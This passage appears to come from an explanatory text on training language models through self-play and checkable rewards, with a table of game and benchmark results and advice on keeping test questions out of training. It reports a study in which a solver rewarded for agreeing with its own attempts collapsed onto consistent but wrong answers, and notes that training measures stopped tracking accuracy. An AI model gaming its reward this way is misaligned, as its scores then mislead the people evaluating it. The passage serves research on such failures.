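| | Series won, before and after self-play | Benchmark average, before and after self-play |
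|---|---|---|
| Three games | 26.7%, 33.5% | 60.6, 62.5 |
| Many games | 39.7%, 42.5% | 62.5, 64.9 |

Self-play on three games improved play at new variants more than self-play on many games did, but improved benchmark scores slightly less. A designer who cares about mathematics should therefore test mathematics as well as new games. The test questions must also stay out of training. If a designer repeatedly uses them to choose the best version of a model, that version's score will partly reflect luck.

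The remaining option is to add a part to the reward that depends on a correct answer or another fact a program can check. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, the judge's error did not grow when correct answers were used instead of the judge to choose the better attempt. But it matters which part of the system has access to the correct answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied a problem-setter that had access to them, paired with a solver that was rewarded for agreeing with its own other attempts. Training collapsed faster than without the correct answers, because clean problems let the solver reach consistent but wrong answers most quickly.

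Filtering the problems that entered training mattered more for stability than the design of the reward did. As the researchers varied the filter's strictness, the measures taken during training stopped tracking accuracy well before accuracy on separate test questions fell.
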